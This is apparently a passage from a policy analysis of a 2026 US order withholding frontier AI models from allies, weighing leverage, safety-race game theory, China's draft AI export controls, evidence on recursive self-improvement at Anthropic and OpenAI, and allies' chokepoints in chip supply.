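Leverage may be weaker than the spending share suggests, because many customers can change models easily. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 5 instead of 2, the possible loss is only a quarter as large. A leader can make up for this by combining threats. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) attributes a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. An ally that could replace Claude with Kimi might still give way if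 the threat also covered chips.

All of this favors selling with conditions attached. Once the leader has cut an ally off, it has nothing left to threaten in that market, and the ally starts to look for other suppliers. Carrying out one threat can make the next more believable to other countries. But the June order came with no demand that allies could have met, so they learned that access was unreliable but not how to keep it.

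Allies can also prepare before anyone threatens them. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models governments that expect pressure and respond by subsidising a domestic alternative and restricting use of the leader's service. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off from the leader completely, and all of them end up worse off than if nobody had used coercion. The leader does better by committing in advance to limit its coercion, because other countries then keep using its service and it keeps more of its power.

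That version describes financial services, which become more useful to each country as others join. This effect is weaker for AI models. A French insurer gains little when a German one uses the same model, apart from shared tools and experienced staff. Allies also haven't come close to a complete break since June. The game-theoretic model is more convincing about the direction of the response than its size, and it suggests that a leader who uses its leverage often will have less of it.

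### A longer lead as a safety margin

A country that is well ahead can spend time testing its models without being overtaken. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes how much safety a lead allows. In its model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can speed up by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

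A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety level s. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The follower has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader can set its safety that high. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. A lead of 0.3 lowers that chance to 40%.

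This is the best theoretical support for protecting a lead, but halving enmity makes the leader as safe as doubling the lead would. If withholding lengthened the lead from 0.20 to 0.22 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of disaster would rise from 60% to 63%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

Withheld models appear to alarm the rival. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the talks who said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. At the time, only some "trusted" American organisations had it. The founder of the Chinese security company 360 said China needed its own Mythos. Officials in Beijing would probably have feared the model even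 if allies had been able to use it, so withholding it from allies can explain only part of their alarm.

Withholding could also add competitors. When capabilities are public and capability and enmity are both set to the paper's benchmark of 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 75% with three. An allied laboratory would have this effect only if it got close to the front, which no European developer has done. Allies that funded an existing American project in return for access would not add a team.

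In later models, competitors race over time instead of choosing their level of safety once. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies advance a technology that could be disastrous for everyone. When the risk is high relative to profits, each company prefers to stop if and only if the others stop. If they can't observe one another well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that another will give up first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Fudenberg and Koh's related result that hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace.

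Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their two-team benchmark, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and 67% when both teams know both. Their teams choose once and have no agreement to monitor. Real developers make choices over years and would need to see whether the others had slowed down, so the newer result seems more relevant to withheld models. A government that keeps its best model secret to protect its lead also makes it harder for a rival to believe that it has stopped.

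None of these game-theoretic models settles whether a leader would use extra time for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI are now holding back some of their strongest AI models for safety reasons. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that governments that see AI as an arms race say they support responsible AI, then delay or weaken concrete limits. A lead makes the world safer only if someone uses it to improve safety, which export controls do not require.

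### Market share and standards

In an American Enterprise Institute article, *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) argues that the United States became the leading technological power by making its products indispensable abroad. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, because more users bring a developer more feedback and more outside software built around its models. Countries that build on American technology are also more likely to adopt American technical standards. He would still deny advanced capabilities to strategic rivals and accepts restrictions on models with clear military uses.

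This means r and d in the formula are larger than they look. If feedback and outside software raised r from 3 to 6, selling would win with a large lead at any weight. The benefits would also accumulate over several years, which a one-period calculation leaves out.

The argument fits operating systems better than AI models, which are usually much easier to replace. Choosing a model as the base for a national system is harder to reverse. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are both built on Alibaba's Qwen. But K2-Think appeared in 2025, before the June order, so the order can't have led its developers to choose Qwen, whose free and capable weights were reason enough.

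Damage to reputation may come more slowly. In July, CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* and Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* both warned that the cutoff could turn foreign customers towards Chinese AI. Since then, American developers have kept growing and hardly any German companies report using Chinese applications, so most of this damage, if it happens, is still to come.

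### When the rival restricts its models too

The leader's choice depends on whether its rival will serve the customers the leader turns away. If the rival also withholds, no customers are diverted to it and d is zero. The table below gives the leader's payoff with a small lead and w = 10, setting the payoff to zero when both withhold. It assumes that the ally buys the American model whenever it can.

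| | China sells | China withholds |
|---|---|---|
| United States sells | −20 | −20 |
| United States withholds | −80 | 0 |

The United States should sell if China sells and, even with a small lead, withhold if China withholds. But once the United States had withdrawn, China would be tempted to sell, because it could take the customers, the revenue and the research that the revenue pays for. Joint withholding would therefore last only if Beijing had its own reasons to keep its models at home or the two countries had an agreement they could verify.

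Beijing does seem to have its own reasons to restrict access. According to The Straits Times, the Ministry of Commerce met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and early July 2026 to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models, both open and closed. Officials also discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology a national security offence. Chinese legal experts had already proposed a tiered system in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers would only need to file basic open-source tools with the authorities, but the state could bar the most sensitive models from public release or keep them for domestic use.

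The draft rules of October 16 were much milder. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they exempt hosted access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. They also exempt technology that is already public, so they would not affect weights that foreigners can download today.

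The outright bans cover models trained on sensitive national data and agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. Large models are restricted, so developers need permission to export them. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, lists the thresholds given by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world. The Biden administration used the same training-operations threshold for closed American weights.

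Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are over the size limit. Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5 is also over it. GLM-5.2, which gained many users during the June cutoff, is well under the limit, at 744 billion parameters.

As far as is publicly known, the rules have not yet stopped any major release. Exporters had to start registering some transfers on October 16, before the rules were final. Within a week, the CCTV-linked account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained rights to publish and license their models abroad. On November 4, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model yet. Public comments closed on November 15, and the ministry had apparently not issued final rules by early December.

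So d has not fallen to zero in the American calculation. The draft puts controls on weights, which the United States no longer controls, but leaves open the kind of access that the United States switched off in June. If Beijing enforced it strictly, allies would lose the main attraction of Chinese models as a fallback, which is a copy that nobody can withdraw. They could still rent the models from Chinese companies, but fewer customers probably would, because their data would go to China and Beijing could cut them off. Each customer who did rent would pay the Chinese developer directly instead of a hosting company.

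In July, when the reports suggested stricter Chinese limits, Jamison called the limits a misstep that the United States should exploit by selling more. With d at zero, selling is worth 10 − 3w. At w = 1 that is 7, so the advice is right for a government interested mainly in revenue and influence. At w = 10 it is −20, and the better response to Chinese withholding would be to withhold as well.

An ally would suffer most if both the United States and China withheld access. Woodward and Rogoyski, who call these two countries "producer states" and all others "dependent states", conclude that open weights are more capable but also more politically exposed than people commonly assume. If both countries withheld, Mistral would become much more valuable to European customers. This would also limit joint withholding, because both countries would lose customers to Mistral, though each would mind that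 less than losing them to the other.

### What the companies want

The formula treats the leader as one player, but a company decides what to build and mostly decides whom to serve. The company receives R directly and bears only part of the harm that a smaller lead does to the country. Suppose the company sets w at 1 and its government sets w at 10. With a large lead, selling abroad is worth 8 to the company and −10 to the government. With a small lead, both want to sell. Open conflict is therefore most likely when the country is far ahead.

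Developers do want to keep some foreign users out. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned officials in Washington that Chinese companies were distilling their models. Distillation helps competitors undercut the developers, so their interests here largely match the government's. But a ban on paying customers in Germany or Japan would cost developers revenue and do much less to protect them.

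A cutoff that hurts Anthropic can bring business to companies that sell other parts of the system, such as Nvidia and Palantir. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and in July, amid talk in Washington of banning such models, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an industry open letter defending them. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

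Commey adds that a developer may favour more restriction than is good for society, because controlled access protects its subscriptions and its data about users even when it doesn't improve security. A company that gives a model away may favour too little restriction, if openness weakens a competitor and the harm from misuse falls on other people. Neither kind of company is therefore a neutral adviser on whether its government should withhold access.

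Officials have their own motives as well. The Stimson Center suggests that the June restrictions may have served as political leverage over the AI industry. If an official wants to make a company more obedient, the lost foreign revenue helps make the threat effective, and the order can achieve that aim even if it shrinks the country's lead.

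## How recursive self-improvement would change catch-up

In recursive self-improvement, a developer uses its current model to write research code, propose experiments and interpret the results. This research yields better training methods, which produce a better model for the next round of research. If each round takes less time than the one before, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability widens. A government that expects this has good reason to value its lead far more than its export revenue.

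### How a fixed lag becomes a growing gap

Suppose capability means the amount of research a developer's models can do in a day, and a follower reaches each level of capability six months after the leader. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower.

Now suppose capability grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is the date at which the formula becomes infinite. Starting 24 months before T, capability takes 12 months to double, then six, then three. The follower, six months behind, has capability 1/(T − t + 6), so the leader is 1 + 6/(T − t) times as capable. The last column of the table shows the same path with a lag of three months.

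| Months until T | Steady doubling, six-month lag | 1/(T − t), six-month lag | 1/(T − t), three-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 |

The lag stayed the same over those two years, but the leader went from being 25% more capable than the follower to seven times as capable, so someone who tracked only the lag would miss the change.

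Real capability cannot become infinite, because chips, electricity and data run out. Suppose progress stops at the level the leader reaches with one month left. The leader is then seven times as capable as the follower. The follower keeps improving, so the ratio falls to 4 after three months and 2 after five, and the follower reaches the leader's level after six. In this example the leader is more than four times as capable for only about four months. The value of the lead depends on whether a country could use those months to do something its rivals could not later undo.

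Followers also learn from leaders, which shortens the lag. But to keep the ratio at 1.25, the lag would have to shrink in proportion to the time remaining, from six months when 24 months remain to about a week when one month remains. DeepSeek needed four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model after seeing that the approach worked. Such learning would slow the growth of the gap but not stop it.

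Assuming a fixed lag may understate how far the follower falls behind. If an ally starts level with the leader 24 months before T, but has fewer chips and improves at half the speed from any given level, it completes its first doubling 12 months after the leader's first and its second 18 months after the leader's second. The gap then widens in time as well as in capability.

A one-time increase in the speed of AI progress would be enough to widen the capability gap between leader and follower. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects automated research to make AI progress two to three times faster, even if it accelerates no further. Capability that used to double every six months would then double every two to three months. A leader six months ahead of a follower on the same path would be four to eight times as capable, rather than twice as capable.

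### When software alone could keep accelerating

New chip factories take years to build, so a rapid acceleration would have to come mostly from better software on chips that developers already own. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth set out the condition for this in 2025 at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The condition depends on r, a measure of the returns to research. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that one common way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing) by the growth rate of research inputs.

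Suppose a developer has fully automated its research. Doubling its software's efficiency lets it run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Progress then speeds up only if r is above 1. If r is 1.2, doubling the research effort makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient, so the next round starts with more than twice as many researchers and goes faster. If r is 0.8, the software becomes only about 1.7 times as efficient, and progress slows because the difficulty of finding good ideas grows faster than the number of researchers.

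How far r is above 1 matters a great deal to a follower. In the simplest version of this model, suppose efficiency is doubling every six months when automation is complete. If ideas never got harder to find, which is the 1/(T − t) path, the formula would diverge after about nine months. It would take 26 months with an r of 1.5 and nearly eight years with an r of 1.1. Both count as explosions in theory, but eight years is long enough for Europe to build several generations of data centres.

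Estimates of r may be too high, because some methods work much better in large training runs than in small ones. When a company discovers such a method and then trains a bigger model with it, part of the measured gain comes from the extra chips, and a software-only acceleration would add few chips. Davidson thinks the bias is small, since companies probably compare models only months apart. In his made-up example, correcting for it reduces a year's efficiency gain from about 3.3 times to 2.5. Even a correction of that size could move r below the threshold if r is close to it, for example by lowering an r of 1.2 to about 0.9.

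Chips also limit how quickly researchers can test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Ryan Greenblatt's equation, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same chips, ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. A follower with as much labour as the leader but a tenth of the chips for experiments would progress at about 35% of the leader's speed. It would probably be even slower, because AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. If this equation is roughly right, a country that wants to stay ahead gains more from controlling chips than from controlling who may use a finished model.

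Forethought has also studied whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. A small early lead can turn into most of world output if growth speeds up with size, whereas shares stay constant if all economies grow at the same steady rate. If two equal economies followed the 1/(T − t) path six months apart, the leader's share of their combined output would rise from 56% with 24 months left to 88% with one month left. But an economy is much harder to speed up than a research programme because it needs power stations, mines and factories, and the leader would have to buy some of what it needs from the countries it was outgrowing.

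### What happened at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) is the best evidence so far that recursive self-improvement has begun. Capability at Anthropic rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

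The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The published measurement comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

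- Capability grows through larger training runs as well as better methods, and AI has mainly sped up the methods. Doubling overall progress therefore requires methods to improve two to three times as fast.
- Finding a better method takes both labour and chips to test it on. If the two matter about equally and the supply of chips grows as before, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
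- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra arrives at a speed-up of roughly ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but other data also suggest a gain, though less strongly. Anthropic said that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa concluded from this in July that coding agents alone plausibly make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, according to METR's *Notes*.

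Tadepalli accepts that progress has accelerated but disputes the cause. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Once he counts those chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Davidson argues that, because only labour has sped up, a doubling of progress has already refuted the strongest bottleneck views, which hold that extra labour is nearly useless without extra chips. If Anthropic's researchers also got many more chips, the doubling is much weaker evidence against those views.

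The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist is more sceptical in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread still active in late 2026. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI agents because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, but this may be the same speed-up happening later at another company. As nostalgebraist points out, progress in the industry's best models did not speed up twice and is not now four times as fast as before.

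Another forum writer, dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), redrew METR's chart and found that a one-time jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits Anthropic's data quite well. On this account, progress still accelerated, but by less.

METR's judgement about the cause deserves some weight because METR saw the redacted evidence and its critics did not. The public data alone cannot establish the cause. In those data, Anthropic started behind OpenAI, sped up about a year after OpenAI did, and took the lead. If OpenAI's 2024 acceleration had been strongly self-reinforcing, Anthropic should not have been able to overtake it.

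### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers track how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. A base model has finished pretraining, the first stage of training. The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and a lower score means better predictions. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and said an avalanche of advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027.

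*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 takes a little over five months at the new rate, compared with more than three years at the old one.

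The old rate was unusually slow, though. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. During that time OpenAI improved its models mainly by training them to reason once pretraining was done. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. That would produce the same sharp bend without any help from AI. gw does not insist that this happened, but it fits the timing, and if true it would make the seven-fold figure a poor guide to 2027.

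Broader measures of capability show no comparable bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR hypothesized on December 5 that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning. If so, a model could be much better at predicting text but only somewhat better at finishing a task.

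In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested whether past progress looks like the 1/(T − t) curve. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later results. Three of the measures had accelerated. Two straight lines described them best, one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. This looks more like the effect of one important invention than of a self-improvement loop. However, several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, and the data end before most of the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI described above.

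Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which warned that loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote that better algorithms have increased capability more than larger training runs have in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The old American control on closed weights started at that threshold, so it would not have covered these models. China's draft export rules include a similar threshold.

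Kaplan nonetheless calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if training each finished model takes relatively little computing power but discovering how to train it takes a great many experiments. A follower that learned the finished method could then skip most of those experiments, so research secrets would become more valuable to steal and more important to protect.

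### Forecasts for the next few years

METR's report caused the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario "AI 2027", to bring its forecasts forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and lose all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They used several methods:

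| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match the present speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. In August, the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by November as much as the group now believes it is. Since that forecast was so far off, the model could easily be wrong again, in either direction.

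Three researchers at AI companies gave a somewhat longer range in a discussion that 张 summarises in *我们距离RSI还有多远*. They agreed that a tenfold increase in AI researchers' productivity within two years was quite credible, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought AI might surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in three to four years. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said the loop could stall if further progress needs a new kind of architecture that current models can't invent.

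Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress still. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives a 10% to 20% chance of a software-driven explosion within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI could keep extracting gains from a fixed stock of chips and real-world data through many factors of ten of improvement, and he thinks the existing evidence is too thin to support much confidence that it could. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts the chance of a software-driven explosion within three years above 50%.

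Davidson's position lies between theirs. He splits the loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's report made him much more confident about the first step and only slightly more confident about the other two. He now thinks AI will automate its own research sooner than he had expected, but that whether progress then keeps accelerating "could go either way". This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, since Anthropic's observations so far come from a period when its supply of chips was growing.

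The disagreement affects the payoff calculation. In the earlier example with a large lead, withholding was worthwhile only if the leader would give up more than 5 units of revenue for a unit of lead. Suppose a government would give up 10 if an explosion is coming and 1 if it isn't. If the chance of an explosion is 20%, Erdil's upper figure, the average is 2.8 and the government should sell. At even odds, the average is 5.5 and the government should narrowly prefer to withhold. Whatever the odds, selling is still better if access through allies reduces the leader's lead only a little.

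### What acceleration would mean for allies

If AI development doubled in speed, a substitute model that a company downloads today would fall as far behind in six months as it used to in a year. Customers could still keep a fallback ready at little cost, but it would do less and less of the work they expect. Fewer customers would therefore leave the leading supplier voluntarily, even if they trusted it less.

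Exclusion would also harm an ally more each month. A German drug company limited to models six months old would be at a mild disadvantage with 24 months left on the 1/(T − t) path and a severe one with three months left. Public investment might arrive too late to help. If European ministries start moving to European suppliers around 2028, they would do so after American developers had automated their research, assuming the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast is right.

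Market share would matter less to the leader. Customers' corrections, third-party software and technical standards help a developer over years, while a decisive lead might form in months. A developer whose own models do most of its research also needs less feedback from foreign users. It would still need revenue from them for as long as money buys chips, so the revenue argument for exporting would be the last to weaken.

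A small delay to a rival would also become more valuable. Six extra weeks of lag add 0.06 to the leader's advantage when 24 months are left and 1.5 when one month is left. Selling now and withholding near the end would be risky, because a government cannot observe how many months are left, and a late restriction would do little against a rival that already had models good enough to automate its own research.

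Acceleration may also reduce foreign access without any government order. As AI researchers become more productive, a developer gives up more research progress for each chip it uses to serve customers, at home or abroad.

### What would help followers keep up

A follower can also use AI to speed up its own AI research. An open-weight model about three months behind the public frontier would give a European laboratory much of the speed-up that American laboratories got from their public models a few months earlier. Chips are the harder constraint, because in Greenblatt's equation a follower with plenty of AI labour but few chips still moves slowly, and AI labour itself needs chips to run.

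Ideas spread through published work and data, and through people who change jobs. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study that compared successive training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did, and most of the improvement in data came from filtering and synthetic text. The datasets were public, so followers could use them. Methods that AI discovers inside a company may spread less easily. Anthropic's redactions show that it already guards such methods, and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss record tells competitors more about its position.

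Theft could remove the lag. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, argues in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that laboratories should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal the most advanced model while AI progress is accelerating. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the weights, of a superhuman AI researcher trained in the near future. If they are right, banning sales to German or Japanese customers would protect very little, and the effort would be better directed at security inside American laboratories.

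A lead in AI research also takes time to become a lead in anything else. Companies must redesign their work around a new model, hospitals must test it, and factories must install machines. Most EU companies were not using AI at all in 2025, and many would gain more from adopting last year's model than from access to this year's. Cyberattacks are an exception, because an attacker can use a better model the day it is ready. Being far ahead for four months might therefore be enough to break into a rival's networks but not to rebuild an economy.

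The strongest models may not be on sale to anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI already hold some back for safety reasons, and a developer whose models were speeding up its own research would have commercial reasons to do the same. American hospitals would then be excluded along with French ones, and an export restriction would add little. Recursive self-improvement therefore strengthens the case for guarding internal models, research methods and the chips used for experiments much more than the case for cutting off allied customers.

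### Signs that catch-up is getting harder

The lag in months would grow if followers could no longer reproduce the leader's progress at the same speed. There is little sign of that so far. But the capability gap can grow even while the lag stays fixed, so the lag is a poor early warning.

Capability scores are more worrying. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that the best open-weight reasoning models gain 13.3 points a year on Epoch's index, with a 90% range of 11.6 to 14.9, while the overall frontier gains 16.6. At those rates the gap would widen by about three points a year. That is slow compared with the average gap of 8 points in 2026, and far slower than in the last months of the 1/(T − t) path. It would be much stronger evidence that followers were dropping out if the difference between the two rates grew from one half-year to the next.

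The time rivals take to reproduce a known breakthrough would also be informative. They took about four months to reproduce reasoning models. If a leader demonstrated a comparable advance and well-funded rivals still had nothing similar a year later, published results would no longer be enough for them to reproduce it.

Other American laboratories provide the toughest test, because they have plenty of chips and face no export restrictions. If one of them pulled steadily away from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, allied laboratories with far less computing power could hardly expect to keep up. An outsider would need to know about unreleased models to see this. OpenAI and Anthropic have now both published loss curves, but they use different test data and split text differently, so their numbers are hard to compare. Running the same test on all of their internal models would solve much of that problem.

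Davidson also asks developers to measure how well their newest algorithms perform when trained with last year's amount of computing. This would show how much progress comes from software alone, and so whether r is above 1. It would be most useful alongside the number of chips each company gives its researchers. If progress kept accelerating while that number stayed flat, Erdil's main objection would fail, and a country with fewer chips could no longer count on a chip shortage to slow the leader.

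## Allied bargaining power and credible promises of access

American companies design the best AI chips, but they depend on allies to make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of these chips, using Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and mostly Korean memory. An ally that lost access to a frontier model could therefore withhold what it supplies in return. That possibility would give Washington a reason to keep its promises of access, even if no ally ever acted on it.

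### What the leader needs from its allies

ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung produce most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to supply their processors with data fast enough. Japanese companies dominate the markets for several materials, including photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing circuits. Allies also supply paying customers, many of the researchers at American laboratories, and electricity and land for data centres.

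No ally has withheld any of these from the United States in a dispute over AI. The times below are rough estimates based on how production works.

| What an ally could withhold | Main suppliers | Time until American developers are short | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lithography machines | Netherlands | A year or more | Taiwanese and Korean factories suffer first |
| Service and spare parts for those machines | Netherlands | Months | The same |
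| Finished AI chips | Taiwan | Weeks | Taiwan relies on American arms |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Weeks to months | An American company, Micron, also makes it |
| Photoresists and other materials | Japan | Months, once stocks run out | Taiwanese and Korean factories suffer first |
| Power for American data centres abroad | Gulf states, Europe | The same day | Investors would avoid the country afterwards |
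| Customers | EU, Japan and others | Months, as contracts end | Local companies lose their best tools |
| Staff | Many countries | Years | Governments can't order emigrants home |

Washington can switch off a hosted model in an afternoon, and a European bank that had built its services on that model would be in trouble on the first day. Most of the allied threats take far longer to work, because installed chips keep running. If American developers were doubling their computing power every year and all deliveries stopped for six months, they would end that period with 71% of the computing power they had planned. Under Greenblatt's equation for software progress, with research labour unchanged, they would then be working at about 86% of the planned speed, which is a real loss but one that builds up over the six months.

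Financial markets would react to a halt in Taiwan's shipments much sooner than research would. Nvidia's share price would fall the same day, and a president might care more about that than about research speed. Foreign sales also help pay for the next generation of chips. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, argues that Nvidia's access to world markets helps the United States sustain a moving 18-month lead over China.

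### Why allies rarely use these threats

The countries with the most to withhold depend on American protection. Taiwan buys American weapons, and the United States has troops in Japan and South Korea. A government in Taipei that feared invasion would be very unlikely to stop shipping chips because it was denied access to an AI model, even one for cyber defence.

ASML sells most of its advanced machines to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, so if the Netherlands carried out a threat to withhold them, it would hurt two other friendly countries and its own most valuable company before it hurt American developers. The Netherlands would also bear its losses alone, while every ally would benefit from any guarantee it won. Allies could share the losses by acting together. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners 2026) reports that the EU and Canada are looking to join forces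 to strengthen their bargaining position.

Using a chokepoint also encourages the customer to end its dependence on the supplier. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on three chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea. Korean factories found other sources and kept running, South Korea put public money into domestic production, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that ASML and TSMC face the same danger, because the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure Washington feels to reproduce it at home. TSMC is already building factories in Arizona, partly for this reason.

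Such threats can also work against the United States. In October 2025 China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended the controls for a year and Washington suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to many more Chinese companies. China could do this because it hosts no American troops that Washington could threaten to withdraw.

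Allies would do themselves less harm by making their cooperation on China depend on access to American models. Washington depends on the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chipmaking machines away from China, and the ban on those machines probably slowed China more than the ban on chips did. If the Dutch government relaxed its controls, ASML would gain sales, and the American lead over China would be at risk. The United States could try to block the sales. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that American rules cover some chip equipment made abroad with American technology, and ASML makes part of its light source in San Diego. Europe also has its own reasons to fear a stronger Chinese chip industry. Still, a quiet hint that allies might cooperate less on China would be more believable than a threat to stop supplying Taiwan.

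### Why a promise of access is hard to believe

An ally gains most from a frontier model by building on it, which means rewriting software, retraining staff and abandoning the old way of working. Each of these steps also makes losing the model more painful, which gives the supplier more to gain by threatening to withdraw it. Economists call this a hold-up problem. It is one form of commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise because whoever makes it will later have reason to break it.

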